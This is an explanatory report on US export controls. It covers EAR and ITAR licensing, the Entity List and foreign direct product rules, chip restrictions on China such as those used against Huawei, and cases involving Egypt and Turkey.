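# US export controls on advanced technology: the legal instruments, the chip restrictions on China, and whether access to AI models can be cut off

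## What an export control is and who runs the US system

An export control is a law that requires a company or person to get the government's permission before sending particular goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Governments have used such controls mainly to keep adversaries from getting weapons and the ordinary-looking parts and machines that go into them. Most American controls are licence requirements, and few are outright bans. The exporter applies for a licence, and officials approve the deal, approve it with conditions, or refuse it. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to limit which AI chips China can buy. For 18 days in June 2026, foreign nationals could not use two models from the AI company Anthropic, under what the company called an "export controls directive".

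Most US export controls are in two sets of regulations. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) under the Arms Export Control Act. They cover the weapons and military technology on the US Munitions List. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover civilian goods and "dual-use" items, meaning civilian products with military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the EAR under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). For 17 years before ECRA, presidents used emergency powers to keep the EAR in force because Congress had let the older export statute lapse.

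Treasury sanctions are a separate system that targets dealings with a country, company or person, whatever the goods. They rest mostly on an emergency statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). A payment to someone on Treasury's blacklist can break sanctions law even if only money crosses a border.

A rule that BIS issues may have been written elsewhere in the government. When BIS announced its rule on rented AI computing in November 2026, it described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's security staff (BIS 2026). The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), took the phrase as a sign that the agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

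### What counts as an export

BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, defines an export as any shipment or transmission out of the United States, which includes emailing a design file abroad or carrying one out on a laptop. A reexport is a movement from one foreign country to another. A transfer (in-country) is a change of user or use inside one foreign country. If a controlled chip goes from Texas to a distributor in Malaysia, then to a different Malaysian customer, then to China, the three steps are an export, a transfer and a reexport. Each step can need its own permission from the US government, even if no American takes part in the last two. A shipment that only passes through a country counts as an export to its final destination.

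An export can occur without anything crossing a border. If someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export". "Release" includes letting the person inspect an item in a way that reveals the technology, or talking about it. So an engineer in California who walks a Chinese colleague on a work visa through controlled design files has exported them to China. The same act in a third country is a deemed reexport. The definition covers source code, the human-readable form of a program, but not object code, the compiled form that a machine runs.

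The EAR and ITAR determine a person's country differently. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, written for its researchers, explains that only the most recent citizenship or permanent residency counts under the EAR, while every citizenship the person holds or has ever held counts under ITAR. An engineer who was born Iranian and is now Canadian is therefore treated as Canadian under the Commerce Department's rules, but as both Iranian and Canadian under the State Department's.

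BIS can also exclude deemed exports from a particular control, as it did in the chip rule of October 2022. Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory, told its staff that the new requirements did not apply to deemed exports. The exclusion mattered because the chip industry employs many Chinese nationals.

Data in transit would be a nightmare under these definitions, so there is a carve-out. Sending or storing unclassified technology or software is no export if end-to-end encryption of an approved standard protects it and nobody intentionally stores it in a country under US arms embargo. Handing over the password is another matter. Anyone who does that knowing that it will release the contents needs the same authorisation as for the contents themselves. (Whether using software or an AI model on somebody else's server is an export is a harder question, and a later section takes it up.)

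### The questions an exporter has to answer

BIS's *Part 732* sets out the steps in order, and the order matters, because an early answer can end the inquiry.

An exporter first has to determine whether an item is "subject to the EAR". The term covers everything physically in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is now, and some foreign-made goods that contain American content or were made using American technology. It excludes items that another agency controls exclusively, such as missiles, which the State Department controls, and reactor vessels, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission controls. It also excludes most published information and the results of fundamental research. An item that is subject to the EAR does not necessarily need a licence, so the exporter has to check the rest of the regulations to find out.

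Exporters classify their own goods using the Commerce Control List, which BIS maintains. They can ask BIS for a ruling, but a wrong classification does not excuse a violation. Each entry on the list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The entry for advanced AI chips is 3A090, where 3 stands for electronics and A for equipment. Computers containing such chips are 4A090, where 4 stands for computers. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are classified as EAR99.

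Each ECCN gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology. The exporter takes these to the Country Chart, a grid with countries down the side and reasons across the top. As BIS instructs, an X in the cell means applying for a licence unless an exception fits. Some ECCNs bypass the chart and name their destinations directly, usually by country group. The groups sort the world by how far Washington trusts a country with particular kinds of goods, and BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups* lists them:

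| Group | Who is in it |
|---|---|
| A | Partners. A:1 to A:4 follow membership of the four international control regimes (conventional arms and dual-use goods, missiles, chemical and biological, nuclear), minus a few members such as Russia; A:5 and A:6 mark out partners for easier treatment |
| B | Most of the world; some licence exceptions depend on it |
| D | Countries of concern: D:1 national security, D:2 nuclear, D:3 chemical and biological, D:4 missiles, D:5 US arms embargo (China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others) |
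| E | Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria |

A country can be in more than one group. Israel, for example, is in both A and D. The State Department, not BIS, decides which countries are in D:5, because that group is taken from the department's list of arms embargoes.

After checking the destination, an exporter has to check the recipient and the use. These checks apply to everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 goods. An office chair can go to China without a licence, but not to a weapons programme or to a buyer under a BIS denial order, which bars the buyer from receiving US exports. Exporters also check the recipient against the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of foreign organisations.

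Last, a licence exception may remove the requirement. Exceptions apply mainly to controls based on the item and its destination, and they generally do not permit a sale to a prohibited user or for a prohibited use.

### One server, two universities

Suppose a company in Texas wants to sell a server full of advanced AI chips to a university in Germany. The server is subject to the EAR because it is in the United States, and it is classified as a 4A090 item. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the licence requirement for such items has applied since 19 November 2026 to country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities. Germany is not among these destinations.

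For AI chips, the seller must also check where the recipient is headquartered, which matters as much as where it is located. BIS confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026, summarised in Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), that shipments to subsidiaries of companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau need a licence wherever the subsidiaries are. This covers the Munich office of a Chinese firm but not a German public university. The seller must also check whether the server will go into a data centre that rents large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, though the threshold is far above what one server supplies. If the university is on no blacklist and plans no weapons project, the Texan company ships the server with the notation "no license required".

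If the buyer of the same item is instead a university in China, the licence requirement applies because China is in D:5. If no exception fits, the seller must apply for a licence, and the outcome depends partly on the review policy BIS has set for that item and destination. Officials will normally refuse an application under a presumption of denial, while case-by-case review leaves the outcome open. In January 2026 BIS moved certain chips for China and Macau from the presumption to case-by-case review, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), so the policy for this application depends on which chips are being exported. Several Chinese universities with military research are also on the Entity List, which adds a further licence requirement.

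If the German university sells its server to the Chinese university, the sale is a reexport of a US-origin item. The German university needs a licence from BIS, even if the sale complies with German law.

Until November 2026, the published EAR still contained a worldwide licence requirement for these servers, which came from the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, so the text alone did not always show whether an exporter needed a licence. In practice, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), exporters needed licences for about 40 countries, and for companies anywhere that were headquartered in China or another D:5 country.

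### Who decides on a licence

BIS receives the application, and Executive Order 12981 of 1995 gives the Departments of State, Defense and Energy the right to review it. Each has 30 days after the referral to recommend approval or denial, and a department that doesn't respond in time is treated as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the case goes to an interagency committee whose chair comes from Commerce. A department that disagrees with the result can appeal through more senior committees to the cabinet and finally to the president. The whole process is supposed to take at most 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for information from the applicant.

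This arrangement provides a check on the Commerce Department, whose other job is to promote American business. It also allows one determined department to slow a sale even if its objections never prevail.

### "Is informed" letters

BIS can require an individual company to get a licence by sending it an "is informed" letter. This is quicker than issuing a public rule, which binds everyone and takes months to draft. The name comes from the wording of the EAR, under which a company needs a licence if BIS "informs" it that a given item, customer or use carries an unacceptable risk. The requirement takes effect when the company receives the letter.

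The Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for anything that, in the department's view, might help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) traces this power to the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). Officials have regularly used it on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, and a public rule often follows. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, received such a notice in August 2022 about its A100 and H100 chips. Six weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the restriction a general rule.

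BIS can issue these letters quickly because each has one recipient, does not have to be written for a whole industry to interpret, and is not published. The government does not release the letters, which tend to include customers' names and suspicions that neither side wants published. The public usually learns of one only because a listed company has to warn its shareholders. The arrangement is unfair because a letter binds only its recipient, so a competitor can keep selling the same product until BIS writes to it too.

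BIS has been extending its power to impose licence requirements by notice. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), its November 2026 rule allows it to do so where it sees a risk that chips will end up in a data centre serving Chinese companies. According to Just Security, the June 2026 order to Anthropic probably used the same authority, but its breadth was unprecedented because it covered every foreign national, while earlier letters had covered specific customers.

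### Penalties

The civil maximum under ECRA is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Penalty Amounts Increased for Import, Export, FTZ, Other Violations* reports the dollar figure, which was set in the 2025 adjustment and still applies. Agencies normally raise such amounts for inflation every January, but a government shutdown stopped the collection of price data for October 2025, and OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* kept the old amounts. For sellers of AI servers, the maximum based on transaction value is the main deterrent because the fixed sum is small relative to their sales. On a $50 million shipment, it allows a fine of $100 million.

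Each wilful violation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. BIS can also bar a company from exporting or receiving US goods, which may harm a firm that depends on American parts more than any fine would.

The EAR's definition of "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS may infer knowledge from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts. A distributor who takes care never to ask where the servers are going therefore cannot safely rely on not knowing as a defence.

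### From agreed lists to acting alone

For most of their history, the United States coordinated these controls with its allies through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which from 1949 kept common lists of what members would not sell to the Soviet bloc. Exceptions needed unanimous consent, so the United States could veto a French or Japanese sale. CoCom closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996 with much looser terms. Its roughly 40 member states agree on control lists by consensus, but each decides on its own licences and none can veto another's sale. Russia is a member and so has a say in what goes on the lists. Even after members agree on changes, putting them into US law is slow. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2018), the BIS rule that adopted the changes from the December 2017 meeting, was published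 in October 2018.

BIS imposed the chip controls of October 2022 without going through this process. It created the entries 3A090 and 4A090 itself, aimed them at China, and had the whole package in force two weeks after releasing it. No other country had agreed to match the controls. Acting alone is fast, but it leaves foreign companies free to sell comparable products. The US has tried to prevent this by seeking similar controls from those companies' governments and by claiming jurisdiction over the companies' products.

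## The arms rules (ITAR) and the control they give over allies' weapons

The State Department's arms rules still apply to a weapon after the sale. A government that buys an American missile, or builds its own missile with one American part, needs US consent before transferring it to anyone else. Most buyers are friendly governments, so the requirement applies mostly to them.

### What the arms rules cover

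The US Munitions List has 21 categories of "defense articles", ranging from rifles to submarines. Stony Brook University's *Where are complete versions of the ITAR and USML available?* reproduces the definition of the term, which covers technical data as well as hardware. The drawings and repair manual for a missile therefore need a licence, just as the missile does. Published information and the general principles taught in engineering courses are exempt.

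Any company in the United States that makes these items must register with the State Department, even if it never sells one abroad. Registration doesn't by itself authorize exports, but a company generally can't get a licence without it. The department decided about 25,000 licence cases worth roughly $200 billion in fiscal year 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *ITAR Sprint Advances General License, Faster Reviews*.

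The rules also cover helping foreigners with weapons, which is called a "defense service". An American engineer needs approval before talking a mechanic in Cairo through a missile repair, even if the engineer brings no documents. Showing the missile's drawings to a foreign colleague in Texas also requires approval, much as with deemed exports under the Commerce Department's rules.

Section 126.1 of ITAR lists the countries to which the State Department refuses sales as a matter of policy. China, Iran and North Korea are on it, and the department added Russia in March 2021 (U.S. Department of State, 2021). Some entries have exceptions. For Somalia, the department can still approve weapons for certain authorised forces, case by case. Countries can also come off the list, which only means that officials will consider applications on their merits. Mondaq's *State Department Issues Two New Rules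 Amending The ITAR* (2026) reports that Ethiopia was removed in September 2026, and Arnold & Porter's *Department Of State Proposes Slate Of Revisions To The ITAR* (2026) reports that Syria was removed on 1 October.

### Why one American part is enough

If a French company builds a cruise missile with an American component that is on the Munitions List, the component stays controlled inside the missile, however small its share of the missile's value. Exporters call this the "see-through rule". In guidance reported in Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Issues ITAR Guidance on 'See-Through Rule'* (2020), the State Department wrote that a component built into a larger system does "not lose its identity". The Commerce Department's rules are less strict because they generally classify a product as a whole, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Navigating the ITAR See-Through Rule*.

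France therefore needs American consent to sell its own missile. Even a buyer who has paid in full needs the State Department's prior approval to reexport an item, transfer it within the same country (which ITAR calls a retransfer), or change what it is used for.

The restriction on use can apply to an ally's military operations. Turkey sent some of its American-made F-16 fighters to northern Cyprus in March 2026, and a former congressional staffer publicly questioned whether this complied with US law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Turkey (Türkiye)* (2026).

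Washington can easily refuse consent. It can hold up the sale by leaving the application unanswered, without having to threaten the French government or persuade the final customer.

### Egypt's missiles

Egypt had bought 24 Rafale fighters from France and wanted 12 more, with SCALP cruise missiles to arm them. The SCALP, made by the European company MBDA, contained an American component. France had approved the export, but in early 2018 the French newspaper La Tribune, citing unnamed sources, reported that the United States was refusing to allow the component's export and that talks over the jets had stalled as a result. Enterprise's *Could a missing US component be sabotaging France's Rafale sales to Egypt?* summarised the report in English.

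In July Florence Parly, the French defence minister, told a parliamentary committee that France could not get the Americans to lift their opposition. She proposed that MBDA develop a similar component that "would avoid ITAR", as quoted in Defense News' *A jet sale to Egypt is being blocked by a US regulation* (2018). She thought the company could do it in a reasonable time for this contract, but conceded that France lacked the means to be fully independent of the United States.

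It is unclear how the dispute ended. Defense Mirror's *France Receives US OK for Export of Scalp Missiles to Egypt*, which also relies on La Tribune, reports that Washington granted the licences after President Macron's visit in April 2018. That is hard to reconcile with what Parly told parliament in July. As a minister speaking on the record, she seems the better source for where things stood that summer. Despite the refusal, Egypt ordered another 30 Rafales in 2021.

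There is no public record of the United States demanding anything from France or Egypt in return for releasing the part. Washington used the licence requirement to withhold it, which delayed the sale, but there is no sign that this changed either country's policy. The French government responded by looking for ways to need fewer American parts.

### Turkey's fighters

The United States made a clear demand that Turkey not take delivery of the S-400, a Russian air defence system it had agreed to buy in 2017 for about $2.5 billion. Turkey was also a partner in building the F-35, the American stealth fighter, and planned to buy 100 of them. American officials feared that Moscow would learn how to detect the F-35 if a Russian radar system operated next to it. In December 2018 Washington approved a possible sale of its own Patriot system as an alternative. The first S-400 shipment arrived anyway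 on 12 July 2019, and the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme five days later, according to Bianet's *Turkey may finally get F-35s a decade after it turned to Russia*.

The Congressional Research Service reports that the Pentagon estimated Turkish companies, which had been making more than 900 parts for the F-35, would lose over $9 billion of projected work. Six finished jets stayed in storage in the United States, which apparently also kept the $1.4 billion Turkey had paid. In December 2019 Congress banned the transfer of any F-35 to Turkey under section 1245 of that year's defence act. The president can waive the ban only 90 days after certifying that Turkey no longer has the S-400, has given credible assurances that it won't accept the system again, and has not bought other Russian equipment that would endanger the F-35.

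The licence ban came a year later, under a 2017 law that punishes large purchases from Russia's arms industry (the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act, or CAATSA). On 14 December 2020, Secretary of State Michael Pompeo (2020) announced in *The United States Sanctions Turkey* a ban on all US export licences for the SSB, Turkey's defence procurement agency. Akin Gump's *International Trade Alert* reports that the State Department immediately stopped approving any specific licence to which the SSB was a party. The ban did not target the Turkish armed forces, but it affected them indirectly because the SSB runs their procurement and modernisation.

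In April 2025 Turkey's foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, said that around $20 billion in purchases of F-16 spare parts had been obstructed. He had an incentive to give a large figure, but Turkey does depend on American parts. Even the KAAN, the fighter it is developing to reduce its reliance on foreign suppliers, currently flies on American F110 engines. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly notified Congress that it intended to license about 80 of these engines, overriding an informal hold by the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Whether the SSB ban blocks such a sale is disputed. Al-Monitor's *Trump hints F-35 breakthrough Turkey ahead NATO summit* (2026) describes the SSB as the fighter's licensed end user, which would likely bring the sale under the sanctions. According to another report, cited by the Congressional Research Service, the manufacturer is expected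 to buy the engines directly, which may avoid the sanctions.

For more than seven years Turkey refused to give up its S-400s. It invested in its own arms industry and in 2025 agreed to buy 20 Eurofighter Typhoons from European countries. On 1 December 2026 President Trump said that Turkey had "agreed to get rid of" the system and would get its F-35s. Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump says Türkiye willing to give up S-400s for F-35s* reports that the US secretaries of defence and state must first verify a transfer of the S-400s. No country has publicly agreed to take them, and Russia claims the right to veto any recipient.

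The Times of Israel's *Trump says Turkey agreed to scrap Russian S-400s* (2026) reports that Turkey's defence minister wants a settlement before the end of the year because the Democrats take control of Congress on 3 January. But even if Trump certified the S-400s' departure in December, the 90-day wait under section 1245 would run into March.

The sanctions on the SSB are separate. According to the Congressional Research Service, Trump can waive or end them after a review of 30 or 60 days unless Congress passes a resolution of disapproval, which he could veto. Press reports that he needs congressional approval to lift them are therefore too strong. A further waiver, which requires its own certification about the security of US systems, needs no review.

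If the S-400s do leave Turkey, Washington will have got what it asked for, seven years late. The licence ban would not be the only reason, since Turkey never stopped wanting the F-35 and its relations with Washington have improved a great deal under Trump.

### Satellites and the cost of control

Suppliers lose business when customers conclude that an American part gives the US a veto. According to Quwa, a defence news site, Indonesia ordered 48 Turkish KAAN fighters, worth around $10 billion, on condition that the aircraft be free of US licensing. This gives Turkey a commercial reason to replace the KAAN's American engine.

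Communications satellites were the longest test of this effect. Congress moved them to the Munitions List in 1999, after allegations that two American manufacturers, Loral and Hughes, had helped Chinese engineers improve their rockets while investigating failed satellite launches. A commercial television satellite then came under the same rules as a missile. Foreign buyers needed American approval for detailed technical discussions as well as for the satellite, and in practice they could not launch it on a cheap Chinese rocket.

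The European manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space responded by offering a satellite advertised as "ITAR-free", with no parts from the Munitions List, and Chinese rockets launched several of them. That label came into doubt in 2013, when the American supplier Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million to settle State Department charges that included misclassifying electronics, some of which had gone into satellites for China. Thales Alenia dropped the product line. By then Congress had allowed the president to move commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's rules. Most of them moved back in November 2014, but the ban on sending them to China remained.

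The American industry most often cited the fall in its share of the world satellite market, from about three quarters in 1995 to about a quarter in 2005. This probably overstates the effect of ITAR. The comparison starts four years before the rule changed, and customers worldwide order only a couple of dozen large communications satellites in a typical year, so a few contracts can change market shares a lot. The telecoms crash after 2000 also cut demand, and European manufacturers had been improving regardless of ITAR. Space Systems/Loral, an American company, was among the best-selling manufacturers around 2010, even though its satellites were still on the Munitions List.

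Better evidence comes from a Commerce Department survey published in 2014, in which American space companies attributed very roughly $1 billion to $2 billion of lost sales over four years to export controls. The companies made these estimates themselves, and they wanted the rules loosened. But it is plausible that they lost that much and that small parts makers were hit hard, since a European buyer could drop them without redesigning much.

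Much like the industry, State Department officials defending the department's 2026 overhaul of ITAR now argue that needless hurdles push allies towards foreign suppliers, ExecutiveGov reports. The department has proposed removing items such as most radar altimeters from the Munitions List, and plans a general licence that would approve in advance specified shipments to a few trusted governments.

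### The exemption for Australia and the UK

Australia, the UK and the United States formed the AUKUS partnership in 2021 to develop military technology together, including nuclear-powered submarines for Australia, but ITAR repeatedly hindered that work. Section 126.7 of ITAR, in force since September 2024, exempts most defence trade among the three countries from licences. Perkins Coie's *Export Control Exemptions Facilitate US Defense And Sensitive Technology Trade* (2026) describes the final version of December 2025, which added a separate exemption for reexports and retransfers in support of the three countries' armed forces.

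The exemption is limited in three ways. It excludes a list of sensitive items, including important missile technology, although exporters can get faster licensing for some of them. British and Australian companies must be approved as authorised users before they can receive anything under it. The main exemption also covers only movements within and between the three countries, so a British company that wants to sell France a system containing an American component generally still needs State Department approval.

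In return for the exemption, Congress required each partner to have export controls comparable to America's. Australia passed a law in 2024 that tightened its own, with new criminal offences for passing controlled technology to foreigners. The exemption spares Australian companies many American licences, but they now need Australian licences in more cases.

### AI and the Munitions List

No general-purpose AI model is publicly known to have been on the Munitions List. But software specially designed for a listed weapon is controlled along with the weapon, whether or not it contains AI.

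The closest thing to an AI control in the current rules is the entry on underwater drones, where control of smaller drones depends on how much they can do on their own. Until October 2026 the entry covered vessels above 3,000 pounds that could operate for long periods without human involvement. Mondaq reports that under the new rule, a vessel of up to 8,000 pounds is covered only if its navigation goes beyond following waypoints, holding position and avoiding collisions. The State Department has also said it intends to review its controls on autonomous capabilities more generally.

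The State Department could extend ITAR to widely used AI models without a new statute. The text of ITAR in Lexaris, a legal database, lets the department designate items with the Defense Department's concurrence, and the last category of the Munitions List covers articles that no other category describes. Encryption was on the list until the 1990s, which is a precedent for including widely used software. However, a chatbot with millions of foreign users would be hard to fit into this system, because every foreign user might raise a licensing question and the department is currently trying to shrink the list to items that give a critical military or intelligence advantage.

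## The Entity List and control over goods made abroad

Under ITAR, one American part is enough to keep a French missile under US control. The Commerce Department's rules for civilian goods are narrower. Whether they cover a phone or chip made abroad depends on how much controlled American content it contains, which tools made it and, increasingly, who is buying it. BIS names the buyers it objects to on the Entity List, but for years listing a company did little to stop foreign factories from supplying it. In 2020 BIS changed that for Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, by combining its listing with controls on goods made abroad. It has since done the same to dozens of others.

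### Getting on the list and off it

BIS started the Entity List in 1997 as a warning about buyers connected with weapons of mass destruction. The current regulations, in eCFR's *Part 744—Control Policy*, allow listing for any activity "contrary to the national security or foreign policy interests" of the United States. Officials need reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that an organisation has taken part in such activity or poses a significant risk of doing so, but they don't have to show that it broke the law. In 2019 BIS listed Hikvision, a Chinese maker of security cameras, over the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, although a Chinese company doesn't break any American export rule by selling its own cameras to Chinese police.

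The End-User Review Committee decides which organisations go on the list. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), its members come from Commerce (which chairs it), State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. A majority can add an organisation, but removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company on the list for years. A department that loses a vote can appeal to more senior officials, much as it can over licences. The company gets no hearing before it is listed, and BIS publishes a short statement of its reasons but not the evidence.

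Each entry states which items need a licence. Most entries cover everything subject to the EAR, including ordinary goods such as office chairs, and licence exceptions are mostly unavailable. Officials review most applications under a presumption of denial, though some entries provide for case-by-case review of certain goods. A listing doesn't freeze the company's money or stop Americans from buying its products.

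Mondaq's *New US Commerce Department Global License Requirements* put the number of organisations on the Entity List and a smaller list of military end users at over 3,000 in autumn 2025. Probably a little more than 1,000 of the Entity List's entries are Chinese, but there is no official running total by country, and the figure depends on how one counts Hong Kong addresses and separately listed branches. BIS added no entries between October 2025 and late November 2026, so the figure has probably changed little.

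A listed company can ask the committee to remove it, usually by arguing that the facts were wrong or that it has changed its conduct. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export restrictions lifted for Chinese entities* describes one such case, in which BIS removed a Chinese entity and six aliases of another after they promised better export compliance. Suing is harder because ECRA exempts BIS's decisions from most of the court review that ordinarily applies to government agencies.

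A listed company often finds it easier to change its name or buy through someone else. BIS listed Tenco Technology in 2019 for trying to buy American electronics for Iranian weapons, then had to amend the entry in 2022 and again in 2024 because the company kept renaming itself (Koren and Spicher, 2026, *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*). A Pakistani weapons research organisation on the list since 2014 bought American goods through other companies that concealed the goods' destination, so BIS had to list those companies too, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). The list therefore works only if BIS keeps updating it. Koren and Spicher found that BIS made additions every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024.

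### The Unverified List and denial orders

BIS also has an Unverified List, for companies it has been unable to check. American officials visit foreign buyers to see whether goods are at the location given in the paperwork, and a company can be listed because its government won't allow the visit. Exporters can still sell to a listed company, but they can't use licence exceptions, and for goods that need no licence they must first get a signed statement about the intended use. Since October 2022, BIS's policy has been to put a company on the Unverified List if its government blocks a check for 60 days, and to start moving it to the Entity List after another 60. The policy mainly affects China, where the commerce ministry has to agree to each visit.

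A denial order bars a company from taking part in any transaction involving items subject to the EAR, and BIS rarely licenses exceptions. It is usually a punishment for breaking the export rules, though BIS can also issue a temporary order to prevent an imminent violation. The Chinese telecoms manufacturer ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks of receiving a denial order in 2018.

### American parts and American tools

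These restrictions apply only to items subject to the EAR. For goods made abroad, exporters have to apply two tests, one for the American parts inside the product and one for the American technology used to make it.

The test for parts is called the de minimis rule. The manufacturer divides the value of the controlled American content by the value of the finished product:

**US share = value of controlled US content ÷ value of the foreign-made product × 100%**

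For most destinations, a foreign-made product is subject to the EAR if its share of controlled American content is above 25 per cent. For Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, the threshold is 10 per cent. For some sensitive content, any amount is enough. For example, a foreign-made product going to China or another country under US arms embargo is subject to the EAR if it contains an American military component that has moved from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's rules.

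If a German machine sells for $10,000 and contains $2,000 worth of controlled American parts, those parts make up 20 per cent of its value. At that share, the machine is outside the EAR if it goes to China but subject to them if it goes to Iran. A part counts as controlled only if it would need a licence to go to the destination country on its own. For a sale to China, the manufacturer can therefore leave out American parts that need no licence to go there, even if they make up half the machine's value.

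The foreign direct product rule is a family of rules that can bring foreign-made items under US export controls because of the American tools used to make them. Each rule has its own conditions, but all include a test of how the item was made. An item can pass this test if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory in which an essential piece of equipment is itself a product of such technology or software. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts testing equipment as essential. Almost every advanced chip factory in the world uses American machines somewhere, so nearly all advanced chips pass this test.

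Each rule then adds conditions about the product, its destination or its buyer. An item that meets them all is subject to the EAR, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) clarified that this doesn't by itself mean the item needs a licence.

Suppose a company in Shenzhen designs a phone processor with American software. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, manufactures it in Taiwan on lines that include American etching and inspection machines, and ships it to a phone factory in China. The chip has no American parts, and the software and machines don't count as content because they aren't part of it. Its US share is therefore zero, so under the de minimis rule it is outside American control.

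Under the product rules, the American machines are enough to satisfy the production test. The result then depends on the chip and the buyer:

| What TSMC ships to China | Is it subject to the EAR? | Does it need a US licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Phone processor for an unlisted company | Generally no | Generally no |
| Phone processor for a listed company whose entry has no product rule attached | Generally no | Generally no |
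| Phone processor for Huawei | Yes | Yes |
| Chip powerful enough to fall under 3A090, for any company | Yes | Yes |

A listing without a product rule therefore doesn't stop TSMC from selling a phone processor to the listed company, because the licence requirement covers "all items subject to the EAR" and the processor isn't one. Huawei was listed without such a rule for a year.

### Huawei

BIS put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List in May 2019, citing charges that Huawei had evaded US sanctions on Iran. Huawei denied the charges. American suppliers now needed licences, and Google stopped providing its apps for new Huawei phones. But Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed its phone processors, and TSMC, which made them in Taiwan, concluded that it could lawfully keep shipping them. Even some American companies found that they could supply Huawei with products outside the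 EAR, and the memory maker Micron resumed some shipments within weeks. Huawei's revenue grew by 19 per cent in 2019.

In May 2020 BIS wrote a product rule for Huawei alone. Foreign factories that used certain American equipment needed a licence to supply chips made to Huawei's designs. TSMC took no new orders from Huawei after the announcement and stopped shipping in mid-September, when the grace period ended. Huawei had accounted for about a seventh of TSMC's revenue.

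The rule still let Huawei buy chips designed by other companies, such as phone processors from Taiwan's MediaTek, even if they were made on the same production lines. In August BIS closed this gap by extending the rule to any foreign-made item produced with the covered American technology or equipment, regardless of who designed it, if Huawei was a party to the deal or the item was going into a Huawei product.

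The hard-drive maker Seagate decided that the rule didn't cover drives from its factories in Asia, and kept selling to Huawei after its competitors had stopped. In 2023 it agreed to pay $300 million over shipments of more than seven million drives, worth about $1.1 billion. BIS's case relied in part on equipment that Seagate used to inspect and test the drives.

Huawei's revenue then fell by 29 per cent, from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021, according to its accounts, and its sales of phones and other consumer products halved. It had been the world's largest seller of smartphones in the second quarter of 2020, but a year later it was no longer among the top five.

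Part of the fall in revenue came from Huawei's sale of Honor, its cheaper phone brand and a large business, in November 2020, although Huawei sold it because it couldn't get parts. Several governments were also excluding Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks. But the timing is fairly good evidence that the product rule caused most of the decline. Huawei grew for more than a year under the listing alone, partly thanks to stockpiles and loyal Chinese customers, and shrank once foreign factories had to stop supplying it.

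BIS also didn't cut Huawei off completely. According to figures that a congressional committee released in 2021, BIS approved 113 licences worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers between November 2020 and April 2021. The $61 billion is the maximum the licences allowed, and companies often ship much less. Qualcomm, for example, could sell processors for 4G phones to Huawei, but not processors for 5G phones. BIS revoked some of the licences in 2024.

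Huawei returned to the high-end phone market in August 2023 with a processor made in China by SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker. By 2024 its revenue had recovered to 862 billion yuan, about 3 per cent below the 2020 figure. The recovery was weaker than that comparison suggests, because the company had been growing at nearly 20 per cent a year before the controls. Still, Huawei survived the American government's use of its strongest tool against a single company.

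### Footnotes

BIS attached the Huawei rule to the Entity List through a footnote. If a company's entry cites "footnote 1", the licence requirement extends to foreign-made goods covered by that rule. This lets BIS add a company to a product rule without rewriting the rule.

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created footnote 4 and applied it to 28 Chinese organisations already on the list, including supercomputing centres and AI companies such as SenseTime. Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule* describes this as a reuse of the approach first built for Huawei. According to BIS's summary table of the product rules, the footnote 4 rule covers "any item" made with the specified technology or equipment, so it applies to ordinary processors and networking chips as well as the most powerful AI chips.

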